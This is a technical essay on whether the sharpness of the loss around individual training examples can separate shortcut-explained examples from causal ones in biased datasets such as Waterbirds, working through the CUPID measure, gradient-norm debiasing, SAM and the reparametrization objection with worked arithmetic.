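# Using the sharpness of the loss around individual training examples to tell shortcut examples from causal ones

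## Shortcut features, causal features and the examples that tell them apart

The sharpness of the loss around a training example measures how fast a model's error on that example grows when the model's parameters change slightly. Some researchers use it to sort examples in biased training data. They propose that low sharpness marks the examples a model gets right by a shortcut, and high sharpness marks those it gets right from the actual cause of the label. The idea belongs to a larger body of work on classifiers that reach correct answers for the wrong reasons, and most of its vocabulary comes from that work.

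### Birds and backgrounds

A shortcut feature predicts the label in the training data but does not determine it. A causal feature, which many papers call a core feature, determines the label and stays predictive when the context changes. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) introduced the standard example, the Waterbirds dataset, in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. They cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto new backgrounds. The task is to label each picture "waterbird" (gulls, pelicans, mallards and so on) or "landbird" (everything else). The bird is the causal feature, and the background is a shortcut because 95% of the waterbirds appear on water and 95% of the landbirds appear on land.

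The training set has 4,795 pictures, and *ExMap* (2024), which proposes a later method for the same problem, gives the exact split:

| | Land background | Water background |
|---|---|---|
| Landbird | 3,498 | 184 |
| Waterbird | 56 | 1,057 |

A rule that ignores the bird and looks only at the background gets 4,555 of these right. The names for the two kinds of example come from *Learning from Failure* (Nam, Cha and colleagues, 2020). An example is bias-aligned if the shortcut points to the correct label, as with a gull over the sea, and bias-conflicting if it points to a wrong label, as with a gull in a bamboo forest. These names describe the picture and its label, not what a particular model does with them. A model may classify a gull over the sea correctly by using the bird, the water or both.

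Networks often don't settle on the bird, even though it is the better guide to the label. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) explains why by separating how reliably a feature indicates the label (predictivity) from how easily a network can extract it (availability). The experiments used artificial data with two features, one that indicated the label 90% of the time and one that did so 85% of the time. When the less reliable feature was amplified 64-fold, networks relied on it much more than a statistically optimal classifier would. Linear models showed little of this bias, but a single hidden layer of nonlinear units was enough to produce it. In images of a coloured circle and a coloured square, an image network also favoured the larger shape, even when its colour was the poorer guide. Backgrounds usually take up more of a photograph than birds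 do, which may be most of the reason networks rely on them in Waterbirds.

Correlation alone therefore does not make a feature a harmful shortcut. Nam and colleagues trained networks to name either the digit or the colour in images of coloured handwritten digits, and found that the other feature reduced accuracy only when it was easier to learn than the target. Colour and digit matched in 99% of the training images. Networks trained to name the digit, with colour as the easier shortcut, scored 50.3% on a test set without the correlation, against 96.4% for networks trained on data without it. Networks trained to name the colour, with the digit as the potential shortcut, scored 99.97%.

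### What average accuracy hides

Sagawa and colleagues trained a standard image network, ResNet-50, on Waterbirds until it classified every training picture correctly. On new pictures, its average accuracy was 97.3%, but its worst-group accuracy was 60.0%. A group here is a combination of label and context, so Waterbirds has four groups, and worst-group accuracy is the lowest accuracy among them.

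Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021) report all four accuracies for a similar network in *Just Train Twice*. It was right on 99.3% of landbirds on land and 96.3% of waterbirds on water, but on only 73.3% of landbirds on water and 72.6% of waterbirds on land. Their worst group does better than 60.0% because they chose the training settings and the stopping point to favour it. The average is again 97.3%, because the convention on Waterbirds is to weight each group by its share of the training set. Waterbirds on land make up 1.2% of that set, so the average would still have been about 96.5% if the network had misclassified all of them.

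The test set has to be less skewed than the training set for any of this to be measurable. Sagawa and colleagues split each kind of bird evenly between the two backgrounds in the validation and test data, because otherwise the small groups would contain too few pictures for a reliable measurement. They could do this because they made the pictures themselves, whereas in data collected from the real world the rare groups are rare in the test set too.

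### Loss, weights and landscape

A classifier outputs a probability for each label. The loss on an example is small when the correct label gets a high probability. The usual loss, cross-entropy, is minus the natural logarithm of the correct label's probability, so it is 0.01 when that probability is 99%, 0.69 at 50% and 4.6 at 1%. The weights are the adjustable numbers inside the network, and ResNet-50 has many millions of them. Training computes the loss on a small batch of examples, moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats. One pass through the training set is an epoch.

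The loss landscape represents each setting of the weights as a point on a map and the loss there as the height of the ground. With two weights, this is a surface with hills and valleys. With millions of weights, it can't be drawn, but the same definitions apply. The landscape is flat around a point if no small change to the weights changes the loss much, and sharp if some small change raises the loss steeply.

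People mostly discuss the landscape of the average loss over all training examples. But each example also has its own loss landscape over the same model parameters, and a trained model sits at the same point in all of them. Suppose two pictures both have a loss of 0.01, and the worst small parameter change of a given length raises the first picture's loss to 0.02 and the second's to 0.80. The model is then in a flat region of the first picture's landscape and a sharp region of the second's. An example's loss and the sharpness around it are therefore different quantities, at least in principle.

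### Sorting without group labels

If someone has recorded the background of every training picture, a fairly direct remedy is group DRO (distributionally robust optimization), which minimizes the loss of whichever group currently has the highest loss. Sagawa and colleagues combined it with strong regularization to stop the network from fitting every training example. In the comparison by Liu and colleagues, group DRO reaches a worst-group accuracy of 91.4% on Waterbirds.

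Group labels for a whole training set are expensive, but the larger obstacle is that annotators can record only shortcuts that somebody already suspects. *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Ye, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) mentions networks for detecting pneumonia that relied on metal tokens in chest X-rays, which differed from hospital to hospital. Nobody would think to label the tokens before noticing them. A signal that comes from training itself is appealing because it doesn't require anyone to suspect the shortcut in advance.

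Researchers first told the two kinds of example apart by when the network learned them. Nam and colleagues plotted the loss on each kind during training. The loss on bias-aligned examples quickly fell almost to zero, while the loss on bias-conflicting examples rose at first and began to fall only once the bias-aligned loss was low. Sagawa and colleagues report that after one epoch on Waterbirds, a network had an average test accuracy of 93.8% but a worst-group accuracy of 6.7%, because it was classifying almost entirely by background. A high loss or a mistake early in training therefore suggests that an example is bias-conflicting.

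Learning from Failure, the 2020 method of Nam and colleagues, uses the loss. It trains two networks side by side. The first has a modified loss under which examples that it already gets right exert the strongest pull on the weights, so that whatever it picked up early becomes entrenched. The second network then counts each example with the weight

$$W = \frac{L_B}{L_B + L_D},$$

where $L_B$ is the loss of the deliberately biased network on that example and $L_D$ the loss of the second. The weight is close to 1 where the biased network fails and the second does not, and close to 0 where the biased network succeeds easily. On coloured digits with 99.5% of the training images bias-aligned, this raised accuracy on balanced data from 35.3% to 63.4%.

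Just Train Twice is a simpler method that uses the network's own mistakes. Liu and colleagues trained a network for a limited time (60 epochs on Waterbirds), collected every training picture it still got wrong, and trained a second network on data in which each of those pictures appeared 100 times. Worst-group accuracy rose from 72.6% to 86.7%, while average accuracy fell from 97.3% to 93.3%. The first network's training has to stop early, because a network trained for long enough gets every training picture right, which leaves none to collect.

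The mistakes were a poor guide to which examples the shortcut explains. They included 49 of the 56 waterbirds on land (87.5%), but those made up only 19.1% of all the mistakes, which implies a set of roughly 257 pictures. Liu and colleagues also report how over-represented each group was, and from this one can work out that about 136 of the 257 were waterbirds on water and about 69 were landbirds on water. More than half of the mistakes were therefore bias-aligned, and over 60% of the landbirds on water were not among them. Liu and colleagues suspect the imbalance of the labels, since waterbirds are only 23% of the training set and a network that is still learning gets many of them wrong whatever the background. Including the waterbirds on water did help retraining, as worst-group accuracy dropped to 80.7% when Liu and colleagues removed them from the set.

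Ranking examples within each label avoids much of that problem. Ghaznavi, Asadollahzadeh and colleagues (2024) did this in *Trained Models Tell Us How to Make Them Robust to Spurious Correlation*, using a fully trained network and pictures it had not trained on. As they narrowed their selection to the examples with the highest loss, the share of bias-conflicting examples rose. So the loss can remain informative after training if it is measured on held-out data.

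*Identifying Spurious Biases Early in Training through the Lens of Simplicity Bias* (Yang, Dziugaite and colleagues, 2024) proposes SPARE, which also works within each label but ignores whether the network's answers are right or wrong. It clusters examples by the network's raw outputs in the first epoch or two, then draws more often from the small clusters. Its worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 91.6%, against 83.1% for Just Train Twice in the same comparison. Yang and colleagues attribute the gain to better sorting, and they find that Just Train Twice groups many bias-conflicting examples with the majority, which fits the arithmetic above.

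They also have a theory of why early outputs separate the groups. In a two-layer network at the very start of training, a shortcut's contribution to the output grows in proportion to its squared magnitude times a difference in counts: the number of examples where it appears with the label minus the number where it appears with the other label. The causal feature's contribution grows with its own squared magnitude times the size of the class. For landbirds in Waterbirds, the counts are 3,498 − 56 = 3,442 for the land background and 3,682 for the bird. Because these are close, the background contributes more than the bird even if its signal is only slightly stronger.

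That proof covers a phase in which the network behaves almost like a linear model. In *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) prove, without the linear approximation, a version of the assumption behind Just Train Twice, that networks learn shortcuts faster. They say this assumption had still lacked theoretical justification. In their setting, the label depends on whether two coordinates of the input differ, while a third coordinate agrees with the label most of the time. The network learns the third coordinate first, exponentially fast, which then hinders it from learning the other two. Accuracy tends to 100% on bias-aligned examples and to zero on bias-conflicting ones. The full result requires the share of bias-conflicting examples to shrink towards zero as the inputs get larger. In any actual dataset that share is fixed, and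 for this case they have only preliminary evidence, which suggests that the network eventually learns the real rule alongside the shortcut.

Benchmark results have become hard to beat. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) weights each example using features extracted by a network, and bias-conflicting groups receive larger average weights than bias-aligned groups with the same label. Its worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds is 90.9%, or 89.3% without group labels even for validation, which is about two points below group DRO. The second figure is probably somewhat inflated, because the method uses the entire validation set as its reference. The standard Waterbirds validation set splits each kind of bird evenly between backgrounds, so it provides some group information even without labels. Even so, a new sorting signal has to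 offer more than an improvement over ordinary training.

Learning from Failure and Just Train Twice both rely on the size of the loss, or on misclassifications, which are a coarse measure of it. CUPID, a 2026 method for making a trained model forget chosen examples, instead sorts examples by the sharpness of the loss around them. Sharpness might provide new information because a network that has fitted all its training data has near-zero loss on almost every training example, bias-aligned or not, but the sharpness around those examples might still differ. However, under cross-entropy, an example that the network classifies correctly with near certainty tends to have a small gradient, so low loss and low sharpness often occur together, and sharpness could turn out to measure the same thing as the loss. Can sharpness separate shortcut examples from causal ones, and does it add any information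 beyond the loss itself?

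## What the sharpness of the loss around one example measures

*Easy to Learn, Yet Hard to Forget* (Kwon, Kim and colleagues, 2026), which introduced CUPID, defines per-example sharpness in two short formulas. Expanding them algebraically shows that the measure is usually very close to the length of a gradient, and that this length has the network's error on the example as a factor.

### One step uphill

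Call the weights $\theta$ and the loss on an example $L(\theta, x)$. The gradient $g$ is a list with one entry per weight, and each entry is the rate at which the loss on that example rises as the weight increases. Together the entries give the direction in which the loss rises fastest. The length of the list, $\|g\|$ (the square root of the sum of the squared entries), is the rate of the rise in that direction. Per-example sharpness is the rise in the loss after one small step that way:

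$$\omega(x) = L\!\left(\theta + \eta\,\frac{g}{\|g\|},\, x\right) - L(\theta, x).$$

Dividing $g$ by its length gives every example a step of the same length, $\eta$, which Kwon and colleagues set to 0.001. To measure one picture, a researcher computes its loss and gradient, moves all the weights by the step, computes the loss again and takes the difference. The researcher then restores the weights before taking a step in the next picture's own direction, so the process doesn't train the network. The formula fails if the gradient is exactly zero, so an implementation needs a safeguard for pictures that the network has fitted to within rounding error.

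The step comes from a training method, sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), which Foret, Kleiner and colleagues (2020) introduced in a paper of almost the same name. They define sharpness for the whole training set, as the largest rise in the average loss $L_S$ that any change $\epsilon$ of length at most $\rho$ can cause:

$$\max_{\|\epsilon\| \le \rho} L_S(w + \epsilon) - L_S(w).$$

Nobody can search all such changes in a network with millions of weights, so Foret and colleagues replace the loss near $w$ with a linear approximation. Within a ball around $w$, a linear function is largest at the surface point in the direction of the gradient, so one gradient computation approximately locates the maximum. SAM steps to that point, computes the gradient there and uses it to update the original weights. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, this reduced the test error of one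 network from 2.2% to 1.6%. The rise in loss from this single step is a lower bound on the true maximum rise, because the step is one of the permitted changes.

In practice, SAM computes the step for a batch or part of a batch, so Foret and colleagues also define $m$-sharpness, in which each group of $m$ examples gets its own worst step. With $m = 1$, it is the sharpness of single examples, averaged over the data. They found that $m$-sharpness tracked the gap between training and test performance better as $m$ got smaller, and suggested that "per-data-point sharpness" deserved study. This is a reason to think that the sharpness of small groups carries information that the sharpness of the whole set does not. But they compared different networks, so their result doesn't show whether the sharp examples within one network differ in kind from the flat ones.

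Sharpness measured on the whole training set can differ greatly from sharpness measured on a single example, because gradients cancel in an average. Suppose a training set has two examples whose gradients have length 1 and point in opposite directions. The gradient of the average loss is zero, so to a first approximation no small step raises the average loss. But for each example, some step of length 0.001 raises its own loss by about 0.001. Ordinary training stops near points where the average gradient is small, but the individual gradients at those points are much less tightly limited.

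### Sharpness and curvature

For a small step, a Taylor expansion (an approximation of a function from its derivatives at one point) splits per-example sharpness into two terms:

$$\omega(x) \approx \eta\,\|g\| + \frac{\eta^2}{2}\,u^\top H u, \qquad u = \frac{g}{\|g\|}.$$

$H$ is the Hessian, the table of all second derivatives of the example's loss with respect to the weights, and $u^\top H u$ is the curvature in the direction of the step. Curvature measures how fast the slope changes, so it is zero on a straight ramp, however steep, and high at the bottom of a narrow bowl, even though the surface there is level. The gradient term therefore depends on how steep the loss is, and the curvature term on how much steeper it gets along the step.

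Papers usually reduce the Hessian to a single number. The top eigenvalue is the greatest curvature in any direction, and the trace is the sum of the curvatures along each weight. Both differ from $u^\top H u$, which is the curvature along a single unit vector $u$ and can't exceed the top eigenvalue.

Much of the literature nevertheless treats "sharp" and "highly curved" as synonyms, and for the average loss at a minimum this is reasonable. Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, derive the connection for a measure called $\epsilon$-sharpness, the largest rise in the loss within a distance $\epsilon$ divided by one plus the loss. At a minimum the gradient is zero, so only the curvature term is left, and $\epsilon$-sharpness comes to about

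$$\frac{\lambda_{\max}\,\epsilon^2}{2\,(1 + L)},$$

where $\lambda_{\max}$ is the top eigenvalue. Foret and colleagues accordingly use "low curvature" and "low sharpness" for the same thing, and they support the claim that SAM finds flat minima with eigenvalues: about 24 at the end of ordinary training and 1.0 with SAM.

Kwon and colleagues apply this usage to single examples, where it no longer holds because a trained network sits near a minimum of the average loss, not of each example's own loss. Cross-entropy keeps falling as the probability of the correct label approaches 1, so every example keeps some gradient. With $\eta = 0.001$, the gradient term is multiplied by 0.001 and the curvature term by 0.0000005, so the curvature would have to be 2,000 times the gradient's length for the two terms to be equal. Unless the curvature is enormous, CUPID's measure is close to a gradient norm multiplied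 by a constant, which doesn't change the order of the examples.

Input curvature is the second derivative of the loss with respect to the pixels, with the weights held fixed, so it describes how the loss responds to changes in the picture rather than in the network. Suppose a model's score is $w^\top x$, a weighted sum of the pixels. The derivative of the score with respect to the weights is the picture $x$, and the derivative with respect to the pixels is the weight vector $w$. If the model gives two pictures the same probability, their input curvatures are equal because they share $w$, but the brighter picture has the larger curvature in the weights. Some research on rare and mislabelled examples uses input curvature, and its results don't automatically carry over to sharpness in the weights. Another problem with input derivatives, which Dinh and colleagues point out, is that an invertible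 change in the preprocessing, such as standardizing the pixel values, can change their relative sizes from picture to picture.

### How much of sharpness is the loss

With two labels, one can write the gradient term out in full. Let the margin $m$ be the network's score for the correct label minus its score for the other one, so that $m$ is positive when the network is right. The probability of the correct label is $p = 1/(1 + e^{-m})$ and the loss is $-\ln p$. The derivative of the loss with respect to the margin is $-(1 - p)$. If $G$ is the length of the margin's gradient with respect to the weights, then

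$$\|g\| = (1 - p)\,G, \qquad \omega(x) \approx \eta\,(1 - p)\,G.$$

With two labels, the error factor is $1 - p = 1 - e^{-L}$, so it depends only on the loss $L$. When the loss is small, this factor is almost equal to $L$, so sharpness is roughly $\eta \times G \times L$ for examples that the network has fitted well. Any information in sharpness beyond the loss must come from $G$, the amount by which a step of unit length can move the margin. With more than two labels, the error factor lies between $1 - p$ and $1.41\,(1 - p)$, depending on how the network spreads the remaining probability over the wrong labels.

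A model whose margin is linear in its weights is the easiest case to compute. Its Hessian for one example has curvature in only one direction, so the top eigenvalue, the trace and the curvature along the step are all equal to $p(1-p)G^2$. For three examples with $G = 10$ and $\eta = 0.001$, the numbers are:

| Probability of the correct label | Loss | Gradient term | Curvature term | Curvature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
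| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.0000005 | 0.99 |
| 0.30 | 1.20 | 0.0070 | 0.0000105 | 21 |
| 0.01 | 4.61 | 0.0099 | 0.0000005 | 0.99 |

The curvature term stays below 1% of the gradient term, and one-step sharpness ranks the examples in the same order as the loss. Curvature is much higher for the uncertain example than for the other two, which have the same value even though the model confidently classifies one correctly and the other incorrectly. The loss on a confidently misclassified example is steep but nearly linear, so moving a little further in the wrong direction hardly changes the slope.

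The choice of measure matters for biased data. Early in training on Waterbirds, a model often confidently misclassifies a waterbird on land. That picture would be among the sharpest examples by one-step sharpness but among the flattest by curvature. An argument that bias-conflicting examples score high on one measure therefore doesn't establish that the other measure will find them.

Deep networks are not linear in their weights, and the margin itself can bend. If $c$ is the margin's own curvature along the step, the expansion becomes

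$$\omega(x) \approx \eta\,(1-p)\left[G + \frac{\eta}{2}\left(p\,G^2 - c\right)\right].$$

The factor $1 - p$ now multiplies every term, including the curvature. An example that the network classifies correctly with near certainty is therefore flat by this measure, unless $G$ or $c$ is very large. A dramatic contrast requires a larger $G$ than one might expect. In the earlier example of two pictures, the loss rises from 0.01 to 0.02 for one and to 0.80 for the other. The margin has to fall by about 0.7 for the first and 4.8 for the second, so a step of 0.001 requires a $G$ of about 700 and 4,800 respectively.

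Even at more ordinary sizes, $G$ can still reverse a ranking based on the loss. A picture with $p = 0.99$ and $G = 100$ is about twice as sharp as one with $p = 0.95$ and $G = 10$, though its loss is about a fifth as large. But it is unclear why $G$ should be related to shortcuts. In the linear model, $G$ is the length of the input vector, so a bright photograph has a larger $G$ than a dark one whatever the model has learned. In a deep network, $G$ also depends on the learned features, and it might well differ systematically between a picture that the network recognizes by the water and one that it recognizes by the bird. The definition doesn't guarantee such a difference or determine which picture would have the larger $G$.

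### The same predictions with a different ranking

There is an older objection to measures of this kind, which is that they depend on how a network happens to store its function. Consider a model with three weights and two input features,

$$f = a\,b\,x_1 + d\,x_2,$$

with $d = 0.5$. Example A has the features $(1, 0)$ and example B has $(0, 2)$, and the correct label is the positive one for both. If $ab = 1$, both have a margin of 1, hence the same probability (0.73) and the same loss (0.31). The derivatives of $f$ with respect to $(a, b, d)$ are $(b, a, 0)$ for A and $(0, 0, 2)$ for B.

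With $a = b = 1$, the gradient of $f$ has length $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$ for A and 2 for B, so B is the sharper example. If $a = 4$ and $b = 1/4$ instead, the product is still 1, so the model gives the same output for every input. But the gradient now has length $\sqrt{4^2 + 0.25^2} \approx 4.01$ for A and still 2 for B, so A is the sharper example.

Suppose someone labels the sharper of these two examples causal. With the first set of weights they pick B, which the model classifies by $x_2$, and with the second they pick A, which it classifies by $x_1$. The feature that causes the label doesn't depend on the model's weights, so this method can be right for at most one of the two sets.

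Dinh and colleagues made the general version of this point about networks of rectified linear units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Doubling the input of such a unit doubles its output (or leaves it at zero). One can therefore multiply all the weights of one layer by a positive number $\alpha$, divide those of the next layer by $\alpha$, and get a network with identical predictions. The gradient with respect to the first layer is divided by $\alpha$, and the gradient with respect to the next layer is multiplied by $\alpha$. They prove that every minimum with a non-zero Hessian has an equivalent minimum whose top Hessian eigenvalue is as large as one likes. They disputed the claim that flat minima explain why networks do well on new data, and concluded that flatness means little unless the parametrization is specified.

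The objection applies less directly to a ranking of examples, because all the examples are measured at the same weights. If rescaling multiplied every gradient by the same number, the ranking would stay the same. It changes only when examples differ in how their gradients are spread across the layers, as A and B do in the extreme. For a very large $\alpha$, the ranking comes to depend only on the second layer's gradients, and for a very small $\alpha$, only on the first layer's.

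Nobody rescales layers by hand before measuring sharpness. Training settles on a particular scale, and weight decay, a common penalty on the sum of the squared weights, favours the balanced version ($1^2 + 1^2 = 2$, against about 16 for the unbalanced one). I would not rely on this too much, though.

ResNet-50 and many other image networks use batch normalization, which rescales each unit's output to a standard spread. The scale of the weights just before it therefore has no effect on the predictions, but the gradient with respect to those weights shrinks as they grow. Dinh and colleagues find that weights can also be rescaled without changing the predictions under weight normalization, a closely related method. The final scale of a layer's weights depends on the optimizer, the weight decay and the length of training, which have little to do with the birds or backgrounds in the images.

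Several researchers have replied with measures that rescaling can't change. *A Reparameterization-Invariant Flatness Measure for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) is an early one. The reply closest to the one-step measure is *ASAM* (2021), short for adaptive sharpness-aware minimization, which allows each weight to move in proportion to its size. In the elementwise form that *SAMSON* (2022) gives, the step is

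$$\epsilon = \rho\,\frac{w^2\,\nabla L(w)}{\|w\,\nabla L(w)\|},$$

where the products are taken weight by weight. To a first approximation the loss then rises by $\rho\,\|w\,\nabla L(w)\|$. Multiplying a weight by 4 divides its gradient by 4, so the product stays the same. According to *SAMSON*, adaptive sharpness also correlates better with performance on new data.

Applied to the toy model, the adaptive version replaces each derivative of $f$ by the derivative times the weight:

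| Weights | Plain length, A | Plain length, B | Adaptive length, A | Adaptive length, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a = 1,\ b = 1$ | 1.41 | 2 | 1.41 | 1 |
| $a = 4,\ b = 1/4$ | 4.01 | 2 | 1.41 | 1 |

A now ranks above B for both sets of weights, but only because A's feature passes through two weights and B's through one. Replacing $d$ with a product of two weights, say $1 \times 0.5$, again leaves the predictions unchanged but raises B's adaptive length to 1.41, the same as A's. Adaptive sharpness therefore removes the dependence on scale but not all dependence on the architecture. Sharpness may still separate shortcut examples from causal ones in the networks people actually train, but any such separation is an empirical fact about a kind of network and a way of training it, and has to be checked again when either changes.

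### Gradient norms as a debiasing signal

One-step sharpness is nearly a gradient norm, so its closest predecessor is per-sample gradient-based debiasing (PGD), which uses gradient norms directly. Ahn, Kim and Yun (2022) proposed PGD in *Mitigating Dataset Bias by Using Per-Sample Gradient*. It first trains a deliberately biased network, with the same kind of modified loss as Learning from Failure. It then computes the norm of the cross-entropy gradient for each training example and continues training from the biased weights, sampling each example with probability proportional to that norm. Random rotations, crops and colour changes add variety to the examples that are sampled often.

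To save computation, Ahn and colleagues use only the gradient of the final layer. Leaving aside that layer's constant terms, the gradient's length is exactly the error in the predicted probabilities times the length of the feature vector the layer receives from the rest of the network. The length of the feature vector therefore takes the place of $G$. On coloured digits, this step took 86 seconds, about 4% of the total training time. CUPID's measure uses the gradient of the whole network and needs another evaluation of the loss for every example.

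PGD did well compared with other methods in 2022. On coloured digits with 0.5% bias-conflicting examples, its accuracy on balanced test data was 96.9%, against 60.9% for ordinary training, 85.8% for Just Train Twice and 91.4% for Learning from Failure. On a harder version with seven shortcuts, each pointing to the wrong label in 10% of the images, it reached 61.4%, while none of the other methods got above 26%. The gains on photographs were more mixed. On CelebA, where the task is to recognize blond hair and gender is the shortcut, worst-group accuracy rose from 47.7% to 88.8%, matching the best competing method. On pictures of six actions, each with a typical location, accuracy rose only from 63.2% to 65.4%.

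Ahn and colleagues also tested whether the gradient norm identifies bias-conflicting examples better than the loss does. When they sampled examples in proportion to the loss rather than the gradient norm, accuracy on the coloured digits fell from 96.9% to 30.6%, well below that of ordinary training. When they replaced losses with gradient norms in Learning from Failure, its accuracy rose from 91.4% to 93.3%. They conclude that the gradient norm is better.

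The first of these results shows that gradient norms make better sampling weights, but it gives little evidence about whether they sort examples better. Between $p = 0.3$ and $p = 0.0001$, the loss grows from 1.2 to 9.2, whereas the error factor $1 - p$, which cannot exceed 1, grows only from 0.7 to almost 1. Sampling by loss therefore concentrates much more heavily on the most confident mistakes than sampling by gradient norm does. That alone could explain much of the difference in results, even if both scores ranked the examples identically. Methods that split examples at a percentile, such as CUPID, use only the ranking.

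The theory behind PGD includes a toy case in which majority and minority examples differ in gradient but not in curvature. The model has one weight, $\theta$, and the loss is $\tfrac{1}{2}(\theta + a)^2$ for each majority example and $\tfrac{1}{2}(\theta - a)^2$ for each minority example. With a split of 95 to 5, ordinary training ends at $\theta = -0.9a$, where the gradient has size $0.1a$ for each majority example and $1.9a$ for each minority example. Ahn and colleagues prove that sampling in proportion to these sizes is optimal for their objective, which comes from an upper bound on the test loss. Each minority example is then sampled 19 times as often as each majority example, which gives the two groups equal influence. The second derivative of the loss is 1 for every example, so sorting by curvature would not separate the groups.

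The example works because no value of $\theta$ fits both groups. A large network can fit every training example, and then all the gradients become small. The timing of the measurement therefore matters, as it does for self-influence, a related score that uses the squared gradient norm.

When the task is to name the digit in coloured-digit images, histograms from the trained networks show larger gradient norms for bias-conflicting examples than for bias-aligned ones. Ahn and colleagues then reversed the task, so that colour, the easier feature, was the target and the network had little reason to use the digit. Of the 271 bias-conflicting examples, 212 fell in the lowest tenth of the range, together with 99.6% of the bias-aligned ones. Ahn and colleagues conclude from this that no bias-conflicting examples stand out. Their counts are less clear-cut, since 59 of the 284 examples above the lowest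 tenth were bias-conflicting (21%, against 0.5% in the data as a whole). But a cut at that point would have missed most of the bias-conflicting examples, and the resulting "sharp" set would have consisted mainly of bias-aligned examples (225 of 284), on which the shortcut was right.

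## The argument that shortcut examples lie in flat regions

Nothing in the definition of per-example sharpness implies that shortcut examples are flat. The reason for expecting it comes from an older idea, that networks which do well on new data sit in flat parts of the loss landscape. Applied to a biased network, the argument has four steps:

1. Models that generalize sit in flat minima.
2. A biased model generalizes over most of the data, and it does so by the shortcut.
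3. The loss on bias-aligned examples is therefore flat.
4. Bias-conflicting examples are hard to fit, so the loss on them is sharp.

The argument moves from whole models in steps 1 and 2 to single examples within one model in steps 3 and 4. There is some evidence that networks relying on easy features lie in flat regions of the loss, but little of it applies to single examples.

### Do networks that generalize sit in flat minima?

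Researchers usually argue that flat minima generalize well. The argument about shortcuts needs the converse, that networks which generalize well are at flat minima. The rescaled networks of Dinh and colleagues are counterexamples, but the converse could still hold for the networks that training produces.

Vani, Tung and colleagues (2024), in *Forget Sharpness*, report both accuracy and sharpness for such networks. They trained two small vision transformers (ViT) and two residual networks on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They used ordinary training, SAM, and a version of SAM with a different perturbation of the weights. The table gives the accuracy of each network, with the top Hessian eigenvalue of its average loss in brackets:

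| Network | Ordinary training | SAM | SAM with modified step |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S/32 | 69.3% (165.6) | 72.8% (14.9) | 74.5% (3.9) |
| ViT-S/16 | 74.3% (59.0) | 78.7% (2.4) | 80.3% (17.1) |
| ResNet-50 | 76.9% (230.4) | 77.5% (170.1) | 77.7% (164.4) |
| ResNet-101 | 78.4% (228.1) | 79.1% (155.1) | 79.3% (170.4) |

These results can support either side of the dispute. SAM made all four networks flatter and more accurate than ordinary training did. But the modified step made two of them sharper and more accurate than SAM did. One of these, ViT-S/16, was about seven times as sharp as with SAM and 1.6 percentage points more accurate. Vani and colleagues conclude that the pursuit of flat minima "could be a red herring".

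I think that switching from ordinary training to SAM often improves both flatness and accuracy, but that one can't infer a network's flatness from its accuracy. For example, an ordinary ResNet-50 is more accurate than an ordinary ViT-S/16, but its eigenvalue is almost four times as large. However, comparing eigenvalues between architectures doesn't mean much, because their weights have different scales.

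### Networks that rely on the easier feature

Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021), in *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, did the most detailed work on the flatness of shortcut solutions. They built training sets in which several features each predict the label perfectly. One adds colour to DSprites, a collection of simple shapes on a black background. In this set, colour, shape, scale and orientation all change together, so a network can get every label right from any one of them. Scimeca and colleagues then tested the networks on pictures in which the features predict different labels.

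Three kinds of network, each trained ten times from different starting weights, all relied on colour more than on any other feature. Their accuracy was close to 100% when colour determined the correct answer. When another feature did, accuracy for two of the three kinds was about 33%, which is chance level with three labels. On UTKFace, a set of about 33,000 photographs of faces, the networks relied most on ethnicity, then gender, then age.

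A network trained on such data almost never ends up using orientation. To get one that does, Scimeca and colleagues trained a network on all combinations of the features, with orientation as the label. They made a colour network in the same way. They then moved each network's weights in two random directions and plotted the loss on the original training pictures, in which every feature predicts the label. The loss surface was wide and flat around the colour network, and narrower and steeper around the orientation network. For faces the difference was smaller, with the surface slightly flatter around the ethnicity network than around the age network.

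They also measured how far they could push a network's weights before retraining made it switch to a different feature. Networks that relied on colour returned to it even when pushed far away, while the others drifted towards colour. Ranked by this distance, the features were in the order colour, shape, scale, orientation. This is close to the order in which networks preferred them, which for the residual network was colour, scale, shape, orientation.

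Their third measurement is an estimate of mean curvature. For a network with weights $\theta$, they averaged the loss over 100 random points at distance $\epsilon$, subtracted the loss at the centre and divided by the squared distance:

$$\kappa \approx \frac{1}{\epsilon^2}\Big(\text{average of } L(\theta + \epsilon r) - L(\theta)\Big),$$

where $r$ is a random direction of length 1. On DSprites, the curvature around the orientation network rose quickly with distance, and the other features had smoother surfaces. On the faces, gender had the steepest surface of the three features, although networks prefer gender to age. So the most and least preferred features on DSprites fit the claim that preferred solutions are flat, but the faces don't fit it well.

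This curvature has little in common with CUPID's measure, so a solution could be flat by one and sharp by the other. The curvature is an average over random directions, each as likely as its opposite, so the gradient cancels out and only the bending of the surface is left. The gradient makes up almost all of CUPID's measure.

Scimeca and colleagues explain the preference by the simplicity of the features. Earlier theory suggests that the probability that a network with random weights computes a particular function falls exponentially with the function's complexity. Simple solutions would then take up more of the weight space, so the weights could change more without leaving them. As a rough measure of complexity, Scimeca and colleagues looked for the smallest network that could learn each feature's labels with less than 1% training error. Colour took about 1,200 parameters, scale 4,600 and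 shape 17,600, while 273,000 were not enough for orientation. The orientation network in the flatness comparison may therefore have fitted its labels less well than the colour network, which could account for part of the difference in flatness.

Shinoda, Sugawara and Aizawa (2022), in *Which Shortcut Solution Do Question Answering Models Prefer to Learn?*, found a similar pattern in language models that answer questions about a passage. When the answer is a phrase from the passage, a model might use the shortcut of looking in the first sentence, looking in the sentence most similar to the question, or picking the only phrase of the right type, such as a date. Models trained on examples where all three shortcuts work relied most on the first sentence. They then trained separate models for each shortcut, using examples where only that shortcut works, and plotted the loss around each model on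 examples where all three work. The loss surfaces around the preferred shortcuts tended to be "flatter and deeper".

"Deeper" means the loss at the centre was also lower. Under cross-entropy, a lower loss usually comes with smaller gradients and less curvature, so the plots don't separate the effect of the shortcut from the effect of a better fit. They also compare one shortcut with another and don't include a model that reads the passage in the intended way.

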